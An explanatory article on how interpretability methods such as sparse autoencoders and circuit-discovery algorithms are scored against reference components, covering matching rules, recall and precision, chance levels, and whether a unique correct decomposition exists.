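# Scoring decompositions of neural networks against reference components

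## What a decomposition is and what a reference is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine this arithmetic, until the outputs fit a set of examples, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Interpretability researchers try to explain this, often by first splitting the network into parts that a person can study one at a time. Such a split is called a decomposition, and each part is a component. To find out whether a method splits networks correctly, researchers can compare its output with a reference, a set of components that they treat as the right answer. They then measure how much of the reference the method found and how much of the method's output is in the reference.

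For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trains a very small network whose input is five numbers. Each number gives the strength of one feature, a property of the input that a network might represent. The network compresses the five numbers into two and must then reconstruct the original five from them. Its last step, the ReLU function, turns negative results into zero.

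How the network uses its two dimensions depends on how often the features occur. If they are nearly always present, it represents only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. If each is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

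Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each of its two neighbours, and at about −0.81 on the two features across from it. The ReLU removes the negative readings. The positive ones are noise that the network has to tolerate or filter, which does little harm to its performance as long as two features rarely occur together.

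The pair of numbers in the middle is the network's activation on a given input, and the five directions are a decomposition of it. The reference is easy to state here because the researchers chose the five features. Someone who saw only the pairs of numbers would have to work out the directions.

### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers, and their activations have thousands of dimensions. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. This list is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer computes its input from the stream and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the token's initial encoding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

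Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head computes a weighted mix of information from the residual streams of other tokens and adds it to the stream of the current token. In "The parents near the car", a head could carry the fact that "parents" is plural to "car", where the model predicts the verb.

MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. Such a layer computes many weighted sums of the stream, passes each sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a weighted combination of the results back to the stream. A neuron is one of these sums together with its nonlinear function. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. An activation is any number the network computes between input and output. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training.

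The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives a reason to study neurons individually. But rotating all the axes of the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged, so there is little reason to look for meaning in the stream's individual coordinates.

Neurons are therefore the obvious first candidates for components. Researchers came to think them poor ones, because many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. *DUNE* (2026) describes a neuron in one of Google's small Gemma 3 models that responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an idea of the scale. Of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, there were only 5,203 for which the later model GPT-4 could write a short explanation that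 captured more than half of the variance. (Some of the shortfall may be GPT-4's, of course. It could have missed simple patterns.)

The usual explanation is superposition, as in the pentagon example but with more dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A network can thus represent many more features than it has neurons, and if it does, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But polysemantic neurons do not by themselves establish superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Two perpendicular features in a two-neuron layer could lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, and both neurons would then respond to both features even though the layer has a dimension for each. The view that neurons are poor units of analysis is also now disputed. *Language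 Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that small sets of neurons can account for a behaviour with about as few units as the learned features that researchers had proposed in their place.

### Three kinds of decomposition

Most of those learned features come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate, shallow network that researchers train on recorded activations of the network they want to understand. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, almost all of whose entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector from that list:

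$$z = f(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, and each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that belongs to that latent. The function $f$ sets most entries to zero. In the standard version, training minimizes the average of

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left term is the reconstruction loss, and the right term penalizes activity in the latents. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction accuracy the SAE trades for fewer active latents. Other versions drop the penalty and directly limit L0, the average number of latents active per input.

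The pentagon shows why sparsity is needed. Any two perpendicular axes reconstruct every pair of numbers exactly, but at most one of them can line up with a feature, because no two of the five directions are 90 degrees apart. The pentagon is no more accurate, but it is sparser because it needs only one active direction when one feature is present, while the axes usually need two.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. SAE dictionaries have since grown. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, or 32 for each dimension of the residual stream, and allowed between 80 and 320 latents to be active at once.

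An SAE describes what is present at one place in the network, whereas a circuit describes how parts work together on a task. A circuit is a subset of the network's nodes and edges that is supposed to carry out the task. Nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, though they can be single neurons or latents. An edge from one node to another means that the second takes as input something the first added to the residual stream.

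Researchers find circuits by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and seeing what changes. Activation patching is the version that uses values from another input, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. For example, in one pair of prompts from the grammar benchmark that Arora and colleagues used, the network should continue "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". The researcher runs the network on each prompt and stores all its activations. In the third run, the network gets "The parents" again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with its stored value from "The parent". If the preference for "are" collapses, that component was carrying something the network needed. The researcher can also put a value from "The parents" into the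 run on "The parent" to see whether it is enough to bring back "are". Automated methods repeat such tests across the network and delete the edges that matter least. The choice of replacement value can change which circuit they find.

Parameter decomposition, the remaining kind, splits the weights themselves into components that sum to the original weights.

### Checks that need no reference

Researchers seldom know the right answer for a real model, so they mostly judge decompositions by other signs. For SAEs the commonest is explained variance:

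$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mathbb{E}[x]\rVert_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average activation. The two perpendicular axes of the pentagon network score 1 while missing at least four of the five features. An SAE can also leave out a rare feature while barely lowering its score, because a feature that occurs once in 100,000 inputs contributes almost nothing to the variance.

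The corresponding check for circuits is faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit $C$ and measures the behaviour with some metric $m$, for instance how far the network prefers "are" to "is". Arora and colleagues scale the result between the fully ablated network ($\varnothing$) and the intact one ($M$), averaging over inputs:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

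A faithful circuit scores close to 1, but the whole network scores exactly 1, so a high score doesn't show that every part of a circuit belongs there. It also doesn't show that the circuit is complete, because networks contain redundant parts. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". They switched off the other MLP neurons in the same six layers, except for four that matter on a large share of all prompts, and measured how far the prediction moved by KL divergence, where 0 means no change. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons kept, 4.56 with none, and 0.07 with the right two. A method that returned only those two neurons would therefore score almost as well as one that returned all six.

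Completeness, a companion to faithfulness, catches some of this. The researcher removes the circuit and keeps the rest of the network, and the behaviour should disappear. For "an", removing the two strong neurons and keeping the other four gave a divergence of only 0.65, so most of the behaviour survived and the test would have revealed the omission. The details of the test also matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that a circuit's accuracy could look up to 85 percentage points higher when the test kept every outgoing edge of the chosen nodes instead of only the edges the method had selected.

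Automated interpretability scores measure whether a component has a describable meaning. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues ran, a language model reads up to 15 passages on which a latent is most active and writes a short description. A separate model then gets the description and 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, and has to identify the ones that do. Its accuracy is the score. A latent that fires on both cats and cars mixes two features, but it can still score very well because "cats or cars" describes it accurately. The procedure also scores each latent separately, so features missing from the dictionary don't affect the scores.

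One can also repeat the analysis with a different random start or a fresh sample of data and check whether the same components reappear. Consistent results rule out some accidents, but a method with a fixed bias will produce the same error each time. For example, principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, always gives the same two axes for the pentagon network when run on the same data. Disagreement between runs is also hard to interpret, because a network with redundant parts may contain several circuits that do the job equally well.

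Korznikov and colleagues set out to produce such failures in a real model. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained constrained ones, whose latent directions started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. For one SAE design, the constrained version reached an explained variance of 0.79, against 0.85 for the ordinary one. For another, the automated interpretability scores were 0.88 for the constrained version and 0.90 for the ordinary one. Training could still move the constrained directions toward features, though. A direction within the 0.8 limit can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature, which is far above chance in a space of 2,304 dimensions. When the researchers froze the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58, so it does depend on the learned directions to some extent. But without a comparison, 0.79 would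 have looked like a respectable score.

### Where a reference comes from

A reference deals with this only if someone has decided beforehand which components are right. Who decides depends on where the reference comes from.

An experimenter can generate data from known features, which then serve as the reference. Korznikov and colleagues also did this: they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, switched on about 20 of them for each sample, added these up, and gave the SAE only the sums. The reference is correct by construction, but the data's resemblance to real activations is open to dispute, because the features here switch on independently of one another, while features of real text are correlated.

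An experimenter can also build the answer into a network, either by writing the weights by hand or by training the network on a task that is supposed to force a particular solution. The experimenter again decides the answer when writing the weights, but training may arrive at a different solution from the intended one. For example, the toy network from the beginning is always given five features, but it keeps only two when the features are common. A reference of five components would then penalize a method that correctly returned two. Careful experimenters therefore check which solution the network learned before scoring a method against it. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt under one cue and to answer from memory under another. Before testing their circuit-finding procedure on them, they confirmed by direct ablation, in six trained models, that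 the two rules relied on different groups of components.

An ordinary language model has no planted components, but people have labelled plenty of text with properties such as the profession in a biography, the sentiment of a review, or the programming language of a piece of code. If these labels serve as the reference, the annotators and whoever drew up the list of labels decide what counts as correct. The labels describe the text, and the network may not represent the same properties or divide them up in the same way. In their work on toy models, Elhage and colleagues discussed how to define a feature and gave the example of AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold might rely on some chemical structure that no human yet understands. No annotator could have labelled that structure, so a method that found it would score lower as a result.

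Researchers can also use the components identified in a published analysis of the same model as the reference. Shilov and colleagues did this with the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified as performing addition in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Of these, 17 were among the 40 neurons that Shilov and colleagues' own scoring ranked highest on addition prompts. The scoring may have failed to find the other 11, or the published list may include neurons that matter little. The 23 neurons in the top 40 that are not on the list may be mistakes, or the earlier study may have overlooked them. Researchers can't tell which from the overlap alone, because the list also came from an interpretability method. Feucht and colleagues learned which directions in the layer carry the arithmetic, then kept the neurons whose output weights lined up with those directions.

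## How recall and precision are computed

Two ratios summarize the comparison between the lists of addition neurons. Recall is the share of the reference that a method found, in this case 17 of the 28 published neurons, or 0.61. Precision is the share of the method's output that belongs to the reference, in this case 17 of Shilov and colleagues' top 40, or 0.43. A method can usually raise its recall by returning more components, but this tends to lower its precision. Researchers therefore often combine the two into their harmonic mean, F1:

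$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For the neurons it comes to 0.50.

Counting was easy here because both lists contain neurons of the same network. An SAE's latents are learned directions, which almost never coincide exactly with reference features. The researcher therefore needs a matching rule that specifies how close a latent must be to a feature to match it, and whether one latent can match several features. The same SAE can get very different scores under different rules.

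### Nearest-neighbour matching

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(f,d)=\frac{\langle f,d\rangle}{\lVert f\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, which is convenient because an SAE can double the length of a latent's direction and halve its activation without changing the reconstruction.

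Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each reference feature $f_i$ with the latent whose decoder direction $d_j$ is closest to it:

$$s_i=\max_j\,\cos(f_i,d_j)$$

Korznikov and colleagues scored SAEs this way on their synthetic data. They took the formula from Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an early attempt to recover known features from toy data. The mean max cosine similarity is the average of $s_i$ over all features.

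To get recall, the researcher picks a threshold $\tau$ and counts the features that have a latent at least that close. For precision, the comparison runs the other way, from each latent to its nearest feature. With $N$ reference features and $L$ latents,

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\#\{i:\max_j\cos(f_i,d_j)\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\#\{j:\max_i\cos(f_i,d_j)\ge\tau\}}{L}$$

Here is an invented example. A network represents four features, A, B, C and D, in perpendicular directions, and an SAE returns six latents:

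| Latent | Nearest feature | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 |
| 2 | B | 0.92 |
| 3 | B | 0.91 |
| 4 | C and D equally | 0.71 |
| 5 and 6 | none | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, only A and B have a latent that is close enough, so recall is 2/4. Latents 1, 2 and 3 pass, so precision is 3/6. At a threshold of 0.7, latent 4 also passes and counts for both C and D, so recall rises to 4/4 and precision to 4/6. The mean max cosine similarity is 0.82 whatever the threshold.

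A recall of 4/4 is hard to accept because latent 4 merges C and D, and nothing else in this SAE distinguishes them. A latent that points midway between $k$ perpendicular features has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.58 for three. Any threshold above 0.71 therefore excludes latents that merge features equally, but latents that merge them unequally can still pass. For example, a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to A could also have a similarity of 0.44 to B.

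No theory determines the threshold. Korznikov and colleagues used 0.8, while Bal (2026) used 0.9 in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, an audit of SAEs trained on a toy network. Averaging the similarities avoids the choice, but an average can hide how they are distributed. The post *research update sparse autoencoder features are bimodal* describes a comparison of latents with a larger SAE dictionary, in which the similarities clustered near 0.3 and 1. An average of, say, 0.65 would describe almost none of those latents. A plot of all the values of $s_i$ is more informative than either summary.

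### One-to-one matching

Under one-to-one matching, no feature or latent can belong to more than one pair. Researchers choose the pairing with the highest total similarity. Even the small example allows 360 ways to give each feature its own latent, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best one without trying them all. In the example, it pairs A with latent 1, B with latent 2, and either C or D with latent 4. Recall and precision then have the same numerator, the number of pairs that pass the threshold.

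| Threshold | Recall, nearest neighbour | Recall, one-to-one | Precision, nearest neighbour | Precision, one-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
| 0.7 | 4/4 | 3/4 | 4/6 | 3/6 |

Recall at 0.7 falls from 4/4 to 3/4 because the merged latent is no longer counted twice. Latents 2 and 3 split B between them, but only one can be matched to B, so the other now lowers precision. It is unclear whether this penalty is fair. If B is "dog" and the two latents respond to large and small dogs, latent 3 may be redundant or may reflect a distinction that the network uses, and cosine similarity can't show which.

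The algorithm also pairs unrelated components, so one-to-one matching still needs a similarity threshold. In the example, the last feature gets a leftover latent with similarity 0. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the matching once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions, and checked whether each latent got the same partner both times. They point out that this can happen even when the similarities are low.

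Applying the threshold after matching can also make recall too low. Suppose two features are 45 degrees apart. One latent points exactly along the first feature, and another lies 45 degrees from the first feature on the other side, perpendicular to the second feature. Matching the first latent to the first feature and the second latent to the second gives a total cosine similarity of 1 + 0. The opposite matching gives 0.71 + 0.71, which is higher, so the algorithm chooses it. Neither pair reaches a threshold of 0.9, so recall is zero even though the SAE found one feature exactly. Researchers can prevent this by discarding all pairs below the threshold before running the algorithm.

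The average similarity of the matched pairs is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adopted it from the literature on independent component analysis, a statistical technique for separating mixed signals:

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(N,L)}\;\max_{M}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\lvert\cos(f_i,d_j)\rvert$$

where $M$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings of size $\min(N,L)$. The example scores 0.64. This is lower than the mean max cosine similarity of 0.82 because C and D can't both use latent 4. The MCC has no threshold, so the pair at 0.71 still contributes 0.71.

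The absolute value in the formula means that a direction and its exact opposite count as the same. This makes sense where the sign of a recovered signal is arbitrary, but most SAEs have latents that can only be zero or positive. The toy network from the previous section stored four features as two opposite pairs. If an SAE had one latent for each pair, every feature would have an absolute similarity of 1 with a latent, so nearest-neighbour recall would be 4/4. With signed similarity, it would be 2/4. Bal used absolute values with nearest-neighbour matching and found latents that were counted as matching two opposite features.

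Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark of synthetic data with known features, added a check for duplicates. They find the nearest feature $i^*(j)$ of every latent, again by absolute cosine similarity, and count how many different features come up:

$$\text{uniqueness}=\frac{\#\{i^*(j):j=1,\dots,L\}}{L}$$

Uniqueness has no threshold either, so latents that represent nothing also get a nearest feature. In the example, latents 1 to 4 account for three different features. If latents 5 and 6 happen to be very slightly closer to A or B than to the other features, uniqueness is 3/6. If one of them is instead closest to the feature that latent 4 left unmatched, uniqueness is 4/6, even though the SAE is no better.

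### Whether a latent fires at the right time

All the scores so far compare directions. They are component-level scores: each feature or latent counts once, however often it occurs. A latent that points the right way should also be active when its feature is present and inactive otherwise, and firing-level scores measure this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match each latent with its nearest feature by direction and then count inputs:

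$$\text{precision}_j=\frac{\#\{\text{latent } j \text{ fires and its feature is present}\}}{\#\{\text{latent } j \text{ fires}\}}$$

$$\text{recall}_j=\frac{\#\{\text{latent } j \text{ fires and its feature is present}\}}{\#\{\text{its feature is present}\}}$$

A latent fires on an input if its activation is above zero. If a latent never fires, its precision is 0/0, which is undefined, so the result depends partly on the value the researcher assigns.

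Now suppose that B, C and D are each present on 100 of 10,000 inputs and never occur together. Latent 2 fires on 60 of the inputs with B, and latent 3 fires on the other 40. Matched with B, both have a firing-level precision of 1, but latent 2 has a recall of 0.6 and latent 3 has a recall of 0.4. Latent 4 fires on all 200 inputs with C or D. Matched with C, it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5.

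At the firing level, therefore, splitting lowers recall and merging lowers precision. With one-to-one matching of directions, the split lowered precision and the merger lowered recall instead. Someone who reads "low recall" without knowing the level at which it was computed could easily diagnose the wrong fault.

A good component-level score doesn't guarantee a good firing-level score, because the first depends on the decoder and the second on the encoder. Bal found latents that never fired when a feature was present, even though their similarity to that feature was above 0.999.

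Accuracy, the share of inputs on which latent and feature agree, is of little use for rare features. A latent that never fires agrees with B on 99% of the inputs in the example. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ordinary classifiers to detect their synthetic features, which averaged 0.9998 in accuracy but 0.974 in F1.

### Scores for circuits

The edges of a circuit have fixed names, such as "from head 3 in layer 2 to head 5 in layer 7". Matching them takes no cosine similarity and no threshold. If $C$ is the set of edges that a method returned and $C^*$ is the reference, then

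$$\text{recall}=\frac{|C\cap C^*|}{|C^*|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|C\cap C^*|}{|C|},\qquad J=\frac{|C\cap C^*|}{|C\cup C^*|}$$

$J$ is the Jaccard overlap, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one set. Swapping the two sets doesn't change it, so it suits comparisons in which neither circuit is the reference. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) used it to compare circuits that the same software found under different settings. $J$ can be computed from precision and recall, since $1/J = 1/\text{precision}+1/\text{recall}-1$. For the neuron lists it is 17/51, or one third. A difference in size alone can make $J$ low. If a circuit of 200 edges lies entirely inside one of 2,000, $J$ is 0.1.

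One can also score nodes instead of edges, which is more lenient. Suppose that in the reference, head X feeds head Y, and head Y feeds head Z. A method that returns the edges from X to Y and from X to Z finds all three heads but only one of the two connections.

Most circuit-finding methods have a setting that controls how many edges they keep. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which works backwards from the network's output and deletes every edge whose removal increases the divergence from the full network's predictions by less than a chosen amount. Each amount gives a different circuit with its own recall. To compare methods over the whole range of settings, Conmy and colleagues used the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots recall, which in this context usually goes by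 the name of true-positive rate, against the false-positive rate:

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{|C\setminus C^*|}{|E|-|C^*|}$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges in the network. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that separates the reference edges perfectly from the rest and 0.5 for random guessing.

Running a method at only a few settings gives only a few points on the plot, so the area under the curve depends on how the researcher joins them. If a method yields a single circuit with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, straight lines from that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot give an area of 0.925. Conmy and colleagues drew pessimistic segments, which assume the worst between points and would give 0.855.

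Both numbers look good, but they can conceal a poor circuit. Under one way of counting, GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 32,491 edges. If 1,000 of them belong to the reference, a recall of 0.9 means 900 correct edges. A false-positive rate of 0.05 sounds low, but it applies to the other 31,491 edges and therefore means about 1,575 wrong ones:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{900}{900+1575}\approx 0.36$$

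Nearly two thirds of the circuit's edges are wrong. With 100 reference edges, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a precision of about 0.05. To reach a precision of 0.9 with 1,000 reference edges, the method would need a false-positive rate of about 0.003, a change barely visible on a ROC plot. These proportions are realistic. One of the references that Conmy and colleagues used, for a task in which GPT-2 small predicts who receives an object, has 1,041 edges. A precision-recall curve would show the problem directly because it leaves out the thousands of irrelevant edges that a method correctly rejected.

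### Scores for groups of components

Published analyses often sort the components of a circuit into groups with a shared role. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, had a language model do this for circuits that human researchers had already analysed, and compared the results. Their component assignment accuracy uses the Hungarian algorithm again, this time to pair the model's groups with the experts' groups. If the model's groups are $K_1,\dots,K_m$, the experts' groups are $G_1, G_2, \dots$ and there are $n$ components in total, the score is

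$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{k}|K_k\cap G_{\pi(k)}|$$

where $\pi$ runs over the one-to-one pairings of groups.

For instance, experts might sort eight heads into groups of four, two and two, while the model splits the group of four into two pairs and merges the two small groups into one. Only one of the pairs can match the group of four, and the merged group can match only one of the small groups, so four of the eight heads count as correct and the score is 0.5. A model that put all eight heads in a single group would also score 0.5. Putting every component in one group requires no analysis, and it always scores the share of components in the experts' largest group, which can be large. The published account of how GPT-2 small compares years, for example, has 12 components in two groups, so this approach would score at least 0.5.

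Haklay and colleagues also measured whether the descriptions of the groups were right. Another language model, the judge, read each group's description and picked the expert description that fitted it best. The score is the share of a group's components that belong under the chosen description, averaged over the model's groups. Several groups may receive the same expert description, so splitting a group doesn't lower the score. In the example, both halves of the group of four would score 1 if the judge matched them to the right expert description, and the merged group would score 0.5. The average would be 0.83, although the same grouping had an assignment accuracy of 0.5.

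### Chance levels

Random components also score above zero, by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions and the number of components. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data has 100 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and the SAEs they trained on it had 3,200 latents. The highest similarity between a given feature and 3,200 random directions is typically about three and a half standard deviations above zero, or about 0.35. A mean max cosine similarity of 0.35 in that experiment would therefore be no better than chance. The similarities near 0.3 in the comparison of two dictionaries may also arise by chance, and the post suggests random noise or dead latents as possible explanations.

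The level falls as the number of dimensions grows. For the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives only about 0.09. The level can be very high in small toy models. If an SAE had ten random latents in a plane, there would be a 79% chance that at least one passed a threshold of 0.9 for a given feature.

Some published scores are close to what random directions would achieve. Bal's SAEs had 128 latents in eight dimensions. With absolute values and a threshold of 0.9, 128 random directions would recover about 11% of the features, and Bal's lowest reported recovery score is 0.11. Song and colleagues tested 16 latents on 16 features, also in eight dimensions. By a rough calculation, random latents would have an MCC of about 0.6 there. Their reported 0.63 for a standard SAE is therefore hardly distinguishable from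 chance, but their 0.97 for an SAE with a fixed number of active latents is far above it.

Chance is much lower for circuits. Two random sets of $k$ edges share $k^2/|E|$ edges on average, which gives an expected Jaccard overlap of about

$$\frac{k}{2|E|-k}$$

The overlap expected by chance is about 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges out of 32,491, and Mahale gives 0.008 for 500 edges. This level is very easy to beat. Two circuits of 200 edges that share only 20 have an overlap of 0.053, about 17 times the chance level, even though each lacks 90% of the other's edges.

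GPT-2 small has only 156 nodes, counting attention heads and MLP layers, and Mahale found that random sets of 1,000 edges or more touch all of them. Such a set would have perfect recall on nodes for any reference, so node scores for large circuits need to be compared with those of random circuits of the same size.

### Denominators and names

The MCC formula divides by the size of the smaller set, so the larger set can contain any number of surplus components without lowering the score. These are useless latents if the SAE has more latents than there are features, and missed features if it has fewer. In the six-latent example, deleting every latent except latent 1 would raise the MCC from 0.64 to 0.95, while recall at a threshold of 0.9 would fall from 2/4 to 1/4.

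SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents. They average firing-level precision and recall over latents, so a feature that no latent matches is left out of the calculation. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tests a perfect control on the same data, with directions that are exactly the first 4,096 features and activations that are exactly right. The control scores 1.0 on both MCC and F1, although its component-level recall is 0.25 because it lacks three quarters of the features.

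Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made this choice because they expect real language models to have more features than any SAE has latents, and they want to measure how well an SAE uses the latents it has. Dividing by 16,384 would cap recall at 0.25 for every such SAE. High recall in their results means that a latent fires on most of the inputs that contain its feature, even if the SAE missed most of the features.

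Bal's audit uses the name "recovery precision" for what is usually called recall. It measures the share of the features represented well by the toy network that have an absolute similarity of at least 0.9 with some latent, so the denominator is the number of reference features. The network represented 22 features well, and the best SAE recovered all of them, for a score of 1.00. That takes at most 22 of the SAE's 128 latents. If the other 106 matched nothing, precision in the usual sense would be no higher than 22/128, or 0.17.

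## Theory: whether there is one right decomposition to recover

Recall counts every reference component that a method misses as an error. This is fair if the reference is the only correct decomposition. If another decomposition is equally good, a method could find that one and still have low recall.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of an explanation rule out all but one candidate. In their framework, an explanation consists of an algorithm and a mapping that specifies which parts of the network carry out the algorithm's steps. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that is valid under fixed standards. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if data can determine its parameters uniquely. Two explanations are incompatible if they address the same behaviour under the same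 standards but name different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

The researchers trained MLPs small enough to search exhaustively. One MLP computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

Their circuit-first search ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept those that computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, it listed the logic gates that fitted the neuron's activations. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

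The algorithm-first search starts from an algorithm, such as "A or B, but not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate results. To test a candidate mapping from intermediate results to neurons, the researcher replaces the neurons' values with their values on another input and checks whether the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same replacement. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 mappings with perfect IIA across both.

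Their detailed listing for another XOR network helps explain why the counts are so high. One of its neurons was most active when both inputs were 0 and least active when both were 1. This neuron computes "neither A nor B" if the boundary between "off" and "on" is 0.321, and "not both" if it is −0.003. The search accepted both readings because it allowed only two values per neuron. Someone who allowed three could say the neuron tracks roughly how many inputs are 0, and would not have to choose a boundary.

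Some of the differences are even smaller. Two algorithms with perfect mappings in that network were

$$\neg(A\land B)\land(A\lor B)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \neg\big((A\land B)\lor\neg(A\lor B)\big)$$

These are the same formula rewritten with De Morgan's law, and their mappings use the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped, so calling them incompatible seems an overstatement.

The differences in location are harder to dismiss. One mapping of the left-hand formula assigns $A\lor B$ to the third neuron of the first hidden layer, and another assigns it to the first neuron. Both assign $\neg(A\land B)$ to the second neuron. If one mapping is the reference and a method returns the other, recall and precision are both 1/2, even though both mappings have perfect IIA.

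The counts also grow quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The circuit-first counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits and excluded gates spread over several neurons. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

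It is unclear how far this applies to large models. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, and a language model computes far more than four things, so it may have fewer still. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish images of the digits 0 and 1, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Those layers had only three neurons each, though, and the rest of the network was too large to search.

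### When a sparse dictionary is unique

An SAE should instead reconstruct the activations with few active latents. The corresponding mathematical problem is dictionary learning, for which some theorems guarantee a unique answer. They assume that each activation vector is $y=Ax$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions and $x$ lists the features' strengths, at most $k$ of which are nonzero.

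Suppose first that the directions are known and only the strengths are in question. The answer depends on the spark of $A$, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) credits the central theorem to Gorodnitsky and Rao (1997) and Donoho and Elad (2003):

$$\lVert x\rVert_0<\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{spark}(A)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\; x \text{ is the unique sparsest solution of } Ax=y$$

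where $\lVert x\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. The proof is short. If another solution $x'$ were at least as sparse, then $A(x-x')=0$, so the columns where $x$ and $x'$ differ would be linearly dependent. But there are fewer than $\text{spark}(A)$ of those columns, which contradicts the definition of spark.

In the pentagon network, any three directions in the plane are dependent, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only inputs with one active feature. It fails for inputs with two. Two features that aren't neighbours, each at strength 1, add up to about 0.62 times the feature between them, so the input looks the same as one where only that middle feature is active.

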